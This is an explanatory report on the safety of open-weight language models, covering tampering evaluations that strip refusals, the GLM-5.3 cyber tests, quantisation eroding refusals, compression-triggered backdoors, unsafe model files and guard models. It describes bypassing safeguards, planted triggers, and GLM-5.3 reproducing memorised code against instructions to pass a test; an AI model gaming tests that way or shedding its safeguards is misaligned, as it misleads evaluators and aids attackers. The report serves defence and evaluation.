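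Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as it is at picking the right option in a harmless test. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that if this is wrong, their estimate may be too high. A person trying to carry out an attack needs a plan that works from start to finish and help when something goes wrong, and a multiple-choice test measures neither. The formula also leaves out any damage the alteration does to the model. On harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. The direct edits did little harm.

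All the models in the study date from 2024 and had only ordinary safety training. The largest has about a seventh as many parameters as Kimi K3. The toolkit can alter models of up to roughly 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight data-centre processors, and Dombrowski and colleagues had to write separate software for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Their results don't give exact figures for current models, but their main finding probably still applies, because it depends only on larger models knowing more and on their refusals being removable.

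### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The toolkit imitates an attacker who has a few dozen examples. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker with OpenAI's own skills and training software. They tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and computer security, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

They trained the model not to refuse and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The biology tasks concerned creating biological threats, and the model could browse the web. For computer security, it practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system.

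They then compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires much stronger protections. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3. They also compared it with open-weight models that anyone could already download. It may have added slightly to the biology capabilities available from those models, but it did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

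Using a very strong attacker makes a reassuring result more convincing. If OpenAI's own staff could not turn gpt-oss into a highly dangerous model, a criminal group with the same weights and less expertise probably couldn't either. But the result covers only two subjects, and only the methods and tools of 2025. It also depends on OpenAI's judgement of a model it wanted to release. Few other developers would have the resources to repeat the exercise at the same standard.

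Comparing new models with existing open-weight models can let the accepted level of danger rise over time. If every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the best one available, each release raises the baseline for the next. With a permitted increase of 5 per cent, ten successive releases could raise the available capability by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single increase looked significant. A fixed limit prevents this, which is a good reason to use both comparisons, as Wallace and colleagues did. However, a fixed limit may also lead a developer to hold back a model whose abilities everyone can already get elsewhere.

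### GLM-5.3, a model that did move the frontier

In August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Testers had already estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had rated GLM-5.2 as similar in computer security ability to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 level with closed models four to seven months older, depending on the type of task. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the general lag at 6 to 12 months.

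CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for computer security so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations because of how well it could attack software. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) and *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware) report the scores. The security research firm Irregular followed in October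 with a test of multi-step simulated attacks.

| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Closed models | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench: build a working attack on a known software flaw | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) | Not reported here |
| Anthropic | Harder internal test: take full control of a program | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 0% |
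| Irregular | Complete a multi-stage attack at least once | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a test that was not identical | All lower |

The first row supports the claim that GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos Preview at this task, because a difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance. But Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists 41 ExploitBench tasks, so the 410 attempts were presumably ten at each, which makes them less informative than attempts at 410 different tasks would be.

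The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. If two equally able models attempted 100 tasks each and solved four in total, one of them would have all four successes about one time in eight. The claim that GLM-5.3 goes beyond earlier open-weight models is still convincing, because CAISI and Irregular reached the same conclusion using other tests.

Tom's Hardware reported that the unmodified model refused about as often as Anthropic's own models. However, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked against safeguarded Claude models.

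Kumari reports that Anthropic also weakened the model's refusals by altering its weights, and that the altered copy could still do most ordinary tasks. This is the fourth step of a tampering evaluation, and the result means an attacker would lose little by removing the safeguards.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models that compete with Z.ai's. Tom's Hardware notes that the company is also considering a stock-market flotation and has been calling for regulation. Its results on the model's abilities are easier to trust than its judgement of the safeguards, because other testers broadly confirm those results. CAISI doesn't sell models, though it belongs to a government competing with China over AI. The comparison with Claude also isn't entirely fair to Z.ai, because Anthropic can add protections to Claude that no developer could attach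 permanently to a downloaded model.

In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with a high refusal rate unless refusals depend heavily on the wording or setting of the request. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that, in a separate test of finding flaws in open-source software, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to, and the headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, refers to this behaviour.

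A test that counts only correct answers can overstate a model's skill at finding new flaws, because the model may be remembering known ones. It overstates the danger by less, since many organisations are slow to install updates and an attacker can still use a known flaw to break into their systems.

The full GLM-5.3 needs a lot of computing power, but Z.ai also released GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 160 GB, or 192 GB with the usual 20 per cent allowance for overhead. That fits on a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory, which costs about $9,500.

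Wallace and colleagues could argue that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download, but Z.ai could not argue this for GLM-5.3, so a case for releasing it has to rest on its benefits. Some of those benefits are real. Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. None of the tests measured whether attackers or defenders gain more, and a tampering evaluation can't settle this because it measures only what attackers could gain.

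### Access through a provider first, weights later

In a staged release, a developer first offers the model through its own service, perhaps only to selected testers, and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on staged release because it lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their plans while they can still withhold the weights.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It published the model's scores on two hacking tests but held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security firms examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai had tested GLM-5.3-Flash less formally by offering it under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter,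 a service that gives access to many models, before identifying itself as the developer.

Trying a model out on a service is a good way to find rare faults. If a fault appears with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 300,000. A popular service reaches that number quickly, but a small team of testers never would. The developer must still notice the fault, which is harder if it looks like a normal answer.

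Offering a model through a service before releasing its weights works much less well for detecting deliberate misuse. Users of the service can't change the weights, so the trial doesn't show what altered copies will do. An attacker also has good reason to wait for the weights, because the developer can monitor the service but not the attacker's computer. The developer, or outside testers it trusts with early access to the weights, therefore needs to run tampering evaluations during the same period.

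Some safeguards that work during the first stage also disappear in the second. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training carries over to the published weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model after it published the weights.

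Delay can also give defenders time to repair their systems, which was the purpose of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say the trusted organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. After a flaw is found, someone must write a repair and users must install it. Two weeks is enough to run a set of tests but probably too short for much of that work. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, which gave defenders far more time than Z.ai's delay did, but only those with access to a closed model could use it.

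In a staged release, the developer has to pay to run the service and gives up some of its lead over competitors. Z.ai could do this because it already sold access to its models, but a university group may have no service to offer. The first stage could also become a formality. If a company has already announced when it will release the weights, its testers have to find something very serious to stop the release, which is another reason to set the rule for that decision beforehand.

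### Splitting the model between user and server

Releasing a model in stages only delays the developer's loss of control. Three other ideas would let people run at least part of a model on their own machines while the developer permanently keeps some control.

One option is for the developer to publish some of the model's layers and keep the rest on its own server. The user's computer would run the published layers and exchange intermediate results with the server. The downloaded file is useless without the server's layers, so the developer could withdraw the model by shutting off the server.

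The main drawback is speed, because each token requires its own round trip over the internet. With a round trip of 50 milliseconds, the model can produce at most 20 tokens per second, even if the computation takes no time. Long documents add another delay. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the layers might pass on 8,192 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, or about 16 KB. A 10,000-token document then requires an upload of about 164 MB, which takes over a minute at 20 megabits per second.

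The user also loses most of the benefits of running a model locally. The model stops working when the connection fails. It is also less private, because the numbers passed between layers encode the meaning of the text, and someone who has the rest of the model may be able to reconstruct much of what the user wrote.

It's also hard to decide where to split the model. If the server keeps only a few layers, an attacker can try to train replacements for them, using the server's outputs as examples. If the server keeps most of the layers, they are much harder to replace, but the system is then close to an ordinary hosted model with extra delays.

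### Locking the weights to certain hardware

A developer could instead publish an encrypted file that only approved chips can open. Some data-centre processors have a protected area that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner. The chip would prove to the developer that it was genuine, receive a key, and decrypt the weights only inside the protected area. The developer could also require the chip to run an approved program, such as one with a filter the owner can't remove. Once the chip had the key, the model could in principle work offline, and the user's text would stay on site.

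This comes closer to what a hospital wants from a local model. But it would exclude most home users, because few personal computers can protect as much memory as a language model needs. It would also prevent hosts from fine-tuning the model freely and researchers from examining its weights, unless the developer allowed for each use in the approved program. Chip makers would have to cooperate, and developers would come to depend on them.

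Attackers would also have the hardware itself and as much time as they wanted to work on it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas of processors. One successful attack would defeat the protection, because the extracted weights would be an ordinary file that anyone could copy to any machine. A bank that uses such chips can limit the damage from a breach by changing its keys, but changing keys wouldn't protect weights that are already public. Hardware locking might therefore delay a leak, which could be useful for a model that will be obsolete within a year. But a developer shouldn't rely on it to contain a model that would be dangerous if it leaked.

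### Running an encrypted model

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A user could then run a model whose weights stay encrypted even in the computer's memory. Unlike hardware locking, this protection relies on mathematics and needs no special chip.

Computing on encrypted numbers is far too slow for large language models, because each multiplication takes many operations on ordinary numbers. If encryption made a model 10,000 times slower, one that normally produces 20 tokens per second would need more than eight minutes for each token. Encrypted numbers also need much more memory, which is already the main limit on which models people can run at home.

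The other problem is who holds the key, and faster computers would not solve it. The model's answer comes out encrypted, and a user who has the key to read it can also use it to decrypt the weights. If the developer keeps the key, the user's machine must contact the developer to have each token decrypted, so the model no longer works offline. In theory, a developer could scramble the whole program so that it ran without a key and still concealed the weights, but no known method is anywhere near fast enough for a language model.

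## Checking the copy that will actually run

Developers test the files they publish, but a cooperative host often runs a different file, which someone has compressed, fine-tuned, merged with another model or repackaged. Compression is often hard to avoid because few models fit on ordinary hardware without it. Kaya (2026) reports in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, often made by third parties with a single command. People usually check that such a copy is still capable, but assume that it still refuses what the original refused.

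### What rounding does to the weights

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. Four bits have 16 possible combinations, so a 4-bit list has 16 values. A common method divides the weights into small groups and spreads the values evenly across each group's range:

step between values = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2^bits − 1).

Take a group of four weights between −0.70 and 0.80. At 4 bits, the step is 1.5 ÷ 15 = 0.1.

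| Original weight | 8 bits (step 0.006) | 4 bits (step 0.1) | 2 bits (step 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| −0.23 | −0.229 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.06 | 0.059 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The third weight is almost exact at 8 bits but five times too large at 2 bits. A real model contains billions of such errors.

The bit count on a file's label is approximate, because people who compress models often keep sensitive parts at higher precision. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured a "4-bit" copy of Qwen3.6-27B at 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" copy at 2.8. The weights of the "4-bit" copy need about 17.7 GB, rather than the 13.5 GB they would need at 4 bits each.

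### Refusals after compression

Recent studies find little change in safety at 8 bits. Kaya found no reliable shift in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Damage is common at 2 bits. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had five linguists rate answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The linguists judged 7.4 per cent of answers from the original unsafe, compared with 7.8 per cent from a 4-bit copy and 13.5 per cent from a 2-bit copy. The 2-bit copy also produced gibberish or repeated itself in 6.3 per cent of answers, up from 0.7 per cent.

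Results at 4 bits conflict, partly because the compression method matters as much as the number of bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared formats across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Formats whose names start with Q belong to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose how to round the weights.

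| Format | Nominal bits | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 points |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies refused noticeably less while the quality of their ordinary answers stayed the same or improved. A GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B lost 68 points on Kadadekar's direct refusal measure, yet its answers matched reference texts better than the original's, so a host who checked only quality would have approved it.

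These results don't show that AWQ or GPTQ is unsafe for every model. In tests by Kharinaev and colleagues, AWQ preserved safety best of three 4-bit methods on a Mistral model, while another method, QUIK, did best on Llama. One 2-bit copy of Llama was even safer than one of the 4-bit copies.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 prompts designed to get round refusals. The original complied with 45.0 per cent of them and a 4-bit copy with 34.8 per cent. But the copy's refusal rate for harmless requests worded in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Compression had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B. When Kaya supplied the start of a compliant answer, the 4-bit copy continued with harmful content in 24.2 per cent of cases, compared with 18.0 per cent for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant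 change.

To explain these differences, Kaya made artificial copies with errors of the same size in a different pattern. Shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise changed the models' behaviour in both directions, with an average effect close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect depends on the exact pattern of errors, which differs from one compressed copy to the next, so two careful studies can disagree about the same model. Halving the errors left Llama's ability to predict text almost unchanged but still reduced its compliance by 5.8 points, a drop that an ordinary quality check would probably miss.

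### Larger losses, and the Q-resafe repair

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reported much larger losses. The researchers compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat with four methods. The uncompressed model answered only 0.3 per cent of harmful requests in their standard test. The table gives the percentages for the compressed copies, with the researchers' own repair method, also called Q-resafe, in the last column.

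| Bits per weight | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 41.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 16.9 | 42.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 29.5 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 67.3 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 38.6 | 40.1 | 36.9 | 82.0 | 12.4 |

Rounding probably didn't cause all of this. AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, as used here, also fine-tuned the model, and fine-tuning alone can weaken refusals, even on harmless data. Much of the damage was also already present at 8 bits, where rounding errors are tiny. But AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so its 8-bit result does conflict with the later studies. Those studies used newer models and different tests, which may explain the conflict.

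The data used during compression matter too. When Chen and colleagues used ten harmful examples instead of harmless conversations, the 4-bit Llama copies made with the three fine-tuning methods answered 71 to 85 per cent of harmful requests. A host who downloads a finished copy may be unable to find out what data its maker used.

Q-resafe trains the compressed copy to answer more like the original:

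1. Give the same prompts to the original model and the compressed copy. Label the original's answer as preferred and the copy's answer as rejected.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which shows how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the answers, and ignoring the sign. Select the weights with the highest scores.
3. Train only those weights to favour the preferred answers, and round the changes to the copy's low-bit format.
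4. Repeat the scoring from time to time, because different weights may become important as training proceeds.

For each pair of answers, the training reduces

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(a) ÷ P₀(a)) − log(P(b) ÷ P₀(b)) ] ).

Here a is the preferred answer and b is the rejected one. P is the probability that the copy being repaired assigns to an answer, and P₀ is that probability before the repair. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training reacts. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected answer reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.22.

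Updating 60 per cent of the weights cut the 4-bit QLoRA copy's share of harmful answers from about 42 per cent to 1.8 per cent in 1.2 processor-hours. Updating only 20 per cent left it at 13.9 per cent. Updating only some of the weights mainly saves time, since ordinary training on preferred and rejected answers made the copies about as safe but took three to eight times as long. Chen and colleagues tested the method on two models from 2023 and 2024, so anyone hosting a newer model would need to check that it works there too.

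A simpler repair leaves the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits and compresses the rest. Chen and colleagues used this repair with AWQ and brought the rate of harmful answers back to about the original model's level. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, select weights that matter for both refusals and bias. Keeping 10 per cent of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 takes more memory, an average of 5.2 bits per weight instead of 4.

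Al Hakim and colleagues also found that compression damages safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. A host whose users write in a language other than English should therefore not rely on safety tests in English.

### Bias and unlearned knowledge

Evidence on how compression affects bias is mixed. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that compression increased stereotyping and unfairness but made models less toxic. Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that compression consistently makes models less fair, but many of the changes they measured are small and some are improvements. All five compression methods improved Qwen-2.5-7B's combined score on StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations.

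Ferrara found a larger problem in how people test for bias. Even when compressed to about one bit per weight, Qwen3.6-27B still refused 98 per cent of directly harmful requests and avoided biased answers in about 97 per cent of ambiguous multiple-choice questions. But an independent AI judge found stereotypes in 24 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions at 4 bits and 27 per cent at about one bit.

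That small difference doesn't establish Ferrara's claim that increased bias is the main side effect of compression. A second judge, from the same model family as the model under test, found fewer stereotypes but a clearer rise, from 4.2 to 7.8 per cent. Ferrara accepts that the increase is provisional. The evidence is stronger that refusal and multiple-choice tests can miss stereotypes in longer answers, whether or not compression caused them.

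Compression can also bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove by unlearning. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.06 to 0.08. In the 4-bit example above, both values round to 0.10, so compression erases the change. If this happens to enough weights, the compressed copy will behave much like a compressed copy of the model before unlearning. The risk is greatest when the developer changed the weights only slightly, to protect the model's general ability. Filtering the training data doesn't have this weakness, since rounding can't restore a fact the model never learned. A host who relies on unlearning should repeat the developer's knowledge tests after compression.

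### Behaviour hidden in the weights

So far the damage has been accidental, but someone can also plant harmful behaviour. Kaya cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which a model was harmless at full precision but misbehaved once compressed. The 2025 experiment attacked GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. A host could test the original thoroughly, compress it with standard software and still end up with a harmful model.

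A planted behaviour may also appear only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Casper and colleagues warn that one person can introduce such behaviour more easily when models are modified and redistributed many times. Ordinary tests are very unlikely to find it. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and 300 test prompts will almost certainly miss it.

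Several precautions reduce the risk:

- Download the original weights from the developer and compress them on a trusted machine. This removes strangers from the chain, but doesn't help if the original contains the planted behaviour.
- Test the compressed copy as well as the original. This can reveal behaviour that compression activates, as long as it doesn't need a secret trigger.
- Compress the model by a second method and compare the answers. A behaviour that depends on one pattern of rounding errors may disappear under another, although an attacker could prepare for several methods.
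- Limit the files, tools and network connections the model can use, so that a trigger nobody has found can do less damage.

Software can also search a model for signs of a trigger, but a clean result doesn't prove that there is none.

### Unsafe files and signatures

Loading a model file can compromise a computer before the model generates any text. Older files for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, often use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. Loading a malicious pickle file can run those instructions with the user's permissions. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict this by default, but users can turn the restriction off.

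The safetensors format is a safer choice because it stores only the weights and a description of them. GGUF files also store data rather than programs, but they can include a chat template, the text pattern that marks which words come from the user and which from the model. An altered template can change the model's behaviour even if the weights are untouched. Some downloads also include their own Python code, which runs only with the host's permission. A host should refuse unless someone competent has read the code, and should first open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine with up-to-date software.

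To check that a file is the one the developer published, a host can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and compare it with the developer's published value. This comparison proves little if an attacker controls the page that provides both the file and the hash. A digital signature is stronger because only someone with the developer's secret key can produce it, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

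Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a model is safe. A compressed copy is a different file, so the original's hash and signature can't be used to verify it. If the person who compressed it publishes the exact software version and settings, another host may be able to repeat the compression and compare the hashes.

### What the documentation leaves out

Model cards often contain little about safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific content, but only 106 cards referred to an acceptable use policy. The figure of 376 may be too high, because the keywords used to identify safety content included "capabilities" and "environment", which can also appear in an advertisement.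 Popular models were no better documented than others.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card. It asks for:

- the base model, any merging, and any other models whose answers helped to train this one;
- how the developer taught the model to refuse, and whether people or another AI judged its answers;
- how the model behaved when asked for harmful help directly, through role play or over several turns, with the size of the test and the identity of the judge;
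- known failures and anything the developer did not test.

The card states that its results apply only to one specific release. Anyone who publishes a modified model is expected to update or replace the card, record the changes and repeat the safety tests. The template lists merging and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) among the changes that require a new evaluation. It doesn't list quantisation, a form of compression, but its general advice to test after even minor modifications covers compressed copies.

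The proposal depends on voluntary and honest reporting. A stranger who uploads dozens of compressed models has little reason to fill in a long form for each. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by the download sites, and they leave signed cards that stay attached to a model for future work. Until then, a host can at least use empty fields to decide what to test.

### A test procedure for the host

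A cooperative host can check a model in six steps:

1. Confirm the source. Prefer the developer's own page, check the hash or signature, and avoid formats that can run code.
2. Read the card for the original and for any modified copy. Write down what is missing, especially the compression method, later fine-tuning and safety tests.
3. Choose a compression format. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows. At 4 bits, Q4_K_M did comparatively well in both Kaya's and Kadadekar's tests, although Kadadekar still rejected one of six such copies.
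4. Give the same prompts to the original and the local copy. Include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, open-ended questions and examples from the host's own work and languages. If the original is too large for the host's computer, rent a machine for the comparison.
5. Compare the answers prompt by prompt, and have a person read a sample. In Kaya's study, an automated judge missed many harmful answers that a human reader counted, often because the answers were cut off early.
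6. Repeat the tests after every change to the weights, the chat template, the running software or its settings.

Most programs choose words partly at random, and a "temperature" setting controls how much. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of their Llama-based models but made no clear difference to their Mistral-based ones. The host should therefore test with the settings users will have and repeat the test several times.

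### How many prompts are enough

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. The arithmetic for spotting rare faults in a staged release applies here too: with a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

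p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

| Prompts without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A clinic's model may therefore refuse all 300 harmful test requests and still answer one in a hundred such requests in use. If it received 1,000 of them a year, it would answer about ten. One failure among the 300 tests would raise the upper limit on that rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

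The prompts must also be independent and resemble what users really ask. Thirty requests reworded ten times each provide much less information than 300 different requests, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. Even a large set of ordinary requests is a poor test for hidden triggers or for resistance to a skilled attacker.

In Kaya's study, 8-bit compression changed the verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, but the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. One new failure is therefore weak evidence that compression has done harm. To compare two copies, the host should count only the prompts on which their verdicts differ and test whether the split between new failures and new passes is more uneven than coin tosses would produce.

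Suppose the local copy is worse on nine prompts and better on three. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. With 15 worse and five better, the probability drops to 4 per cent. For the Llama copy that refused more, 54 answers changed in one direction and 13 in the other. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in two million tests.

A small test can miss a small loss of safety. If 30 of 300 answers change, at least 21 must become unsafe and at most 9 become safe for the loss to pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. That is a net loss of 4 percentage points. A host who needs to detect a smaller loss has to use more prompts.

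## Filtering and restricting a model on the user's machine

A model that passes its tests will still answer some harmful requests. Providers of hosted models catch some of these requests with filters in their data centres. People who build on open models have to assemble their own filters from tools that often duplicate each other or don't work together, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). Someone who runs a model on their own machine and wants safeguards can still rebuild much of what a provider offers. The main component is a guard model, a second and usually smaller model that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe.

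### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a school runs a small model for its pupils, and one pupil asks how to find out a friend's email password.

1. **Input check.** The school's program sends the question to the guard, which returns a label and sometimes a category, such as "privacy". If the label is "unsafe", the program can stop here, before the main model has done any work.
2. **Main model.** If the question passes, the main model receives it with the school's standing instructions and writes an answer. It may also refuse, if its safety training is intact.
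3. **Output check.** The guard classifies the answer, usually together with the question. This catches harmful answers to questions that looked harmless.
4. **Decision.** The program shows the answer, replaces it with a refusal or holds it for a person. The password question needs only a refusal, but if a pupil writes about suicide, a member of staff should know.

The host has to decide how to handle each label. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has three labels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). A school might block everything labelled "controversial", while a newspaper might allow it.

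The program also needs a rule for when the guard fails. If the guard crashes, the program must either let everything through or block everything until someone restarts the guard. A guard may also return something other than a label. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that NVIDIA's guard (in 13.6 per cent of its responses) and one of IBM's (in 11.1 per cent) sometimes behaved like ordinary assistants and wrote the harmful text they were supposed to classify. The program should therefore treat anything other than a valid label as a failure and never show the guard's text to the user.

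Checking answers also delays them, because the program can't show an answer until the guard has approved it. One version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by checking each token as the main model produces it. Models that reason at length before answering need a check on that reasoning too, since it can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that guards were worst at judging such reasoning. A host can hide the reasoning from users.

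### Choosing a guard model

Several companies publish guard models that anyone can download. The table compares them using three studies. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards and reported an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Young tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. The delays come from *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* by Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), who developed a rival guard. They timed 15 models in one run, with one request at a time. Memory is calculated from the number of parameters and covers only the weights. A dash means the study did not test the model or did not include it in the timing comparison.

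| Guard | Memory at 16 bits / 4 bits | Typical delay | F1, requests | F1, answers | Harmful prompts caught (Young) | Harmless prompts allowed (Young) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 2 / 0.5 GB | 21 ms | 48 | 51 | 58% | 64% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 16 / 4 GB | 63 ms | 73 | 66 | 22% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 24 / 6 GB | 86 ms | 67 | 63 | – | – |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 4 / 1 GB | – | 49 | 50 | 45% | 94% |
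| ShieldGemma 9B | 18 / 4.5 GB | – | 60 | 58 | 32% | 96% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 16 / 4 GB | – | – | – | 77% | 88% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (Alibaba) | 1.2 / 0.3 GB | 37 ms | 85 | 82 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8 / 2 GB | 97 ms | 88 | 83 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 16 / 4 GB | 153 ms | 88 | 84 | 82% | 91% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B (NVIDIA) | 16 / 4 GB | 243 ms | 86 | 81 | 45% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 42 / 10.5 GB | – | 87 | 81 | – | – |

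Qwen3Guard did well in both accuracy tests, and its smallest version lost little accuracy. Wu and colleagues' test may have slightly favoured it, because Alibaba made both Qwen3Guard and one of the three AI models that labelled the test data. But the 8B version also came first in Young's test, which did not use those labels.

The studies disagree about other guards. Wu and colleagues found Llama Guard 3 8B much better than the 1B version, while Young found the reverse. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) also favoured the 1B version, which detected 76 per cent of threats compared with 33 per cent for the 8B. The 1B version may detect more threats partly because it flags more prompts of every kind. In Young's test, it blocked 36 per cent of harmless prompts. ShieldGemma blocked far too much in one study and too little in the other.

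The wording around the request may account for some of this. When Young changed only the template used to present the prompt to the guard, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen3Guard 8B and Granite Guardian 3.3 changed by about one percentage point. A host should use the format that the guard's developer recommends and check that the software running the guard doesn't alter it.

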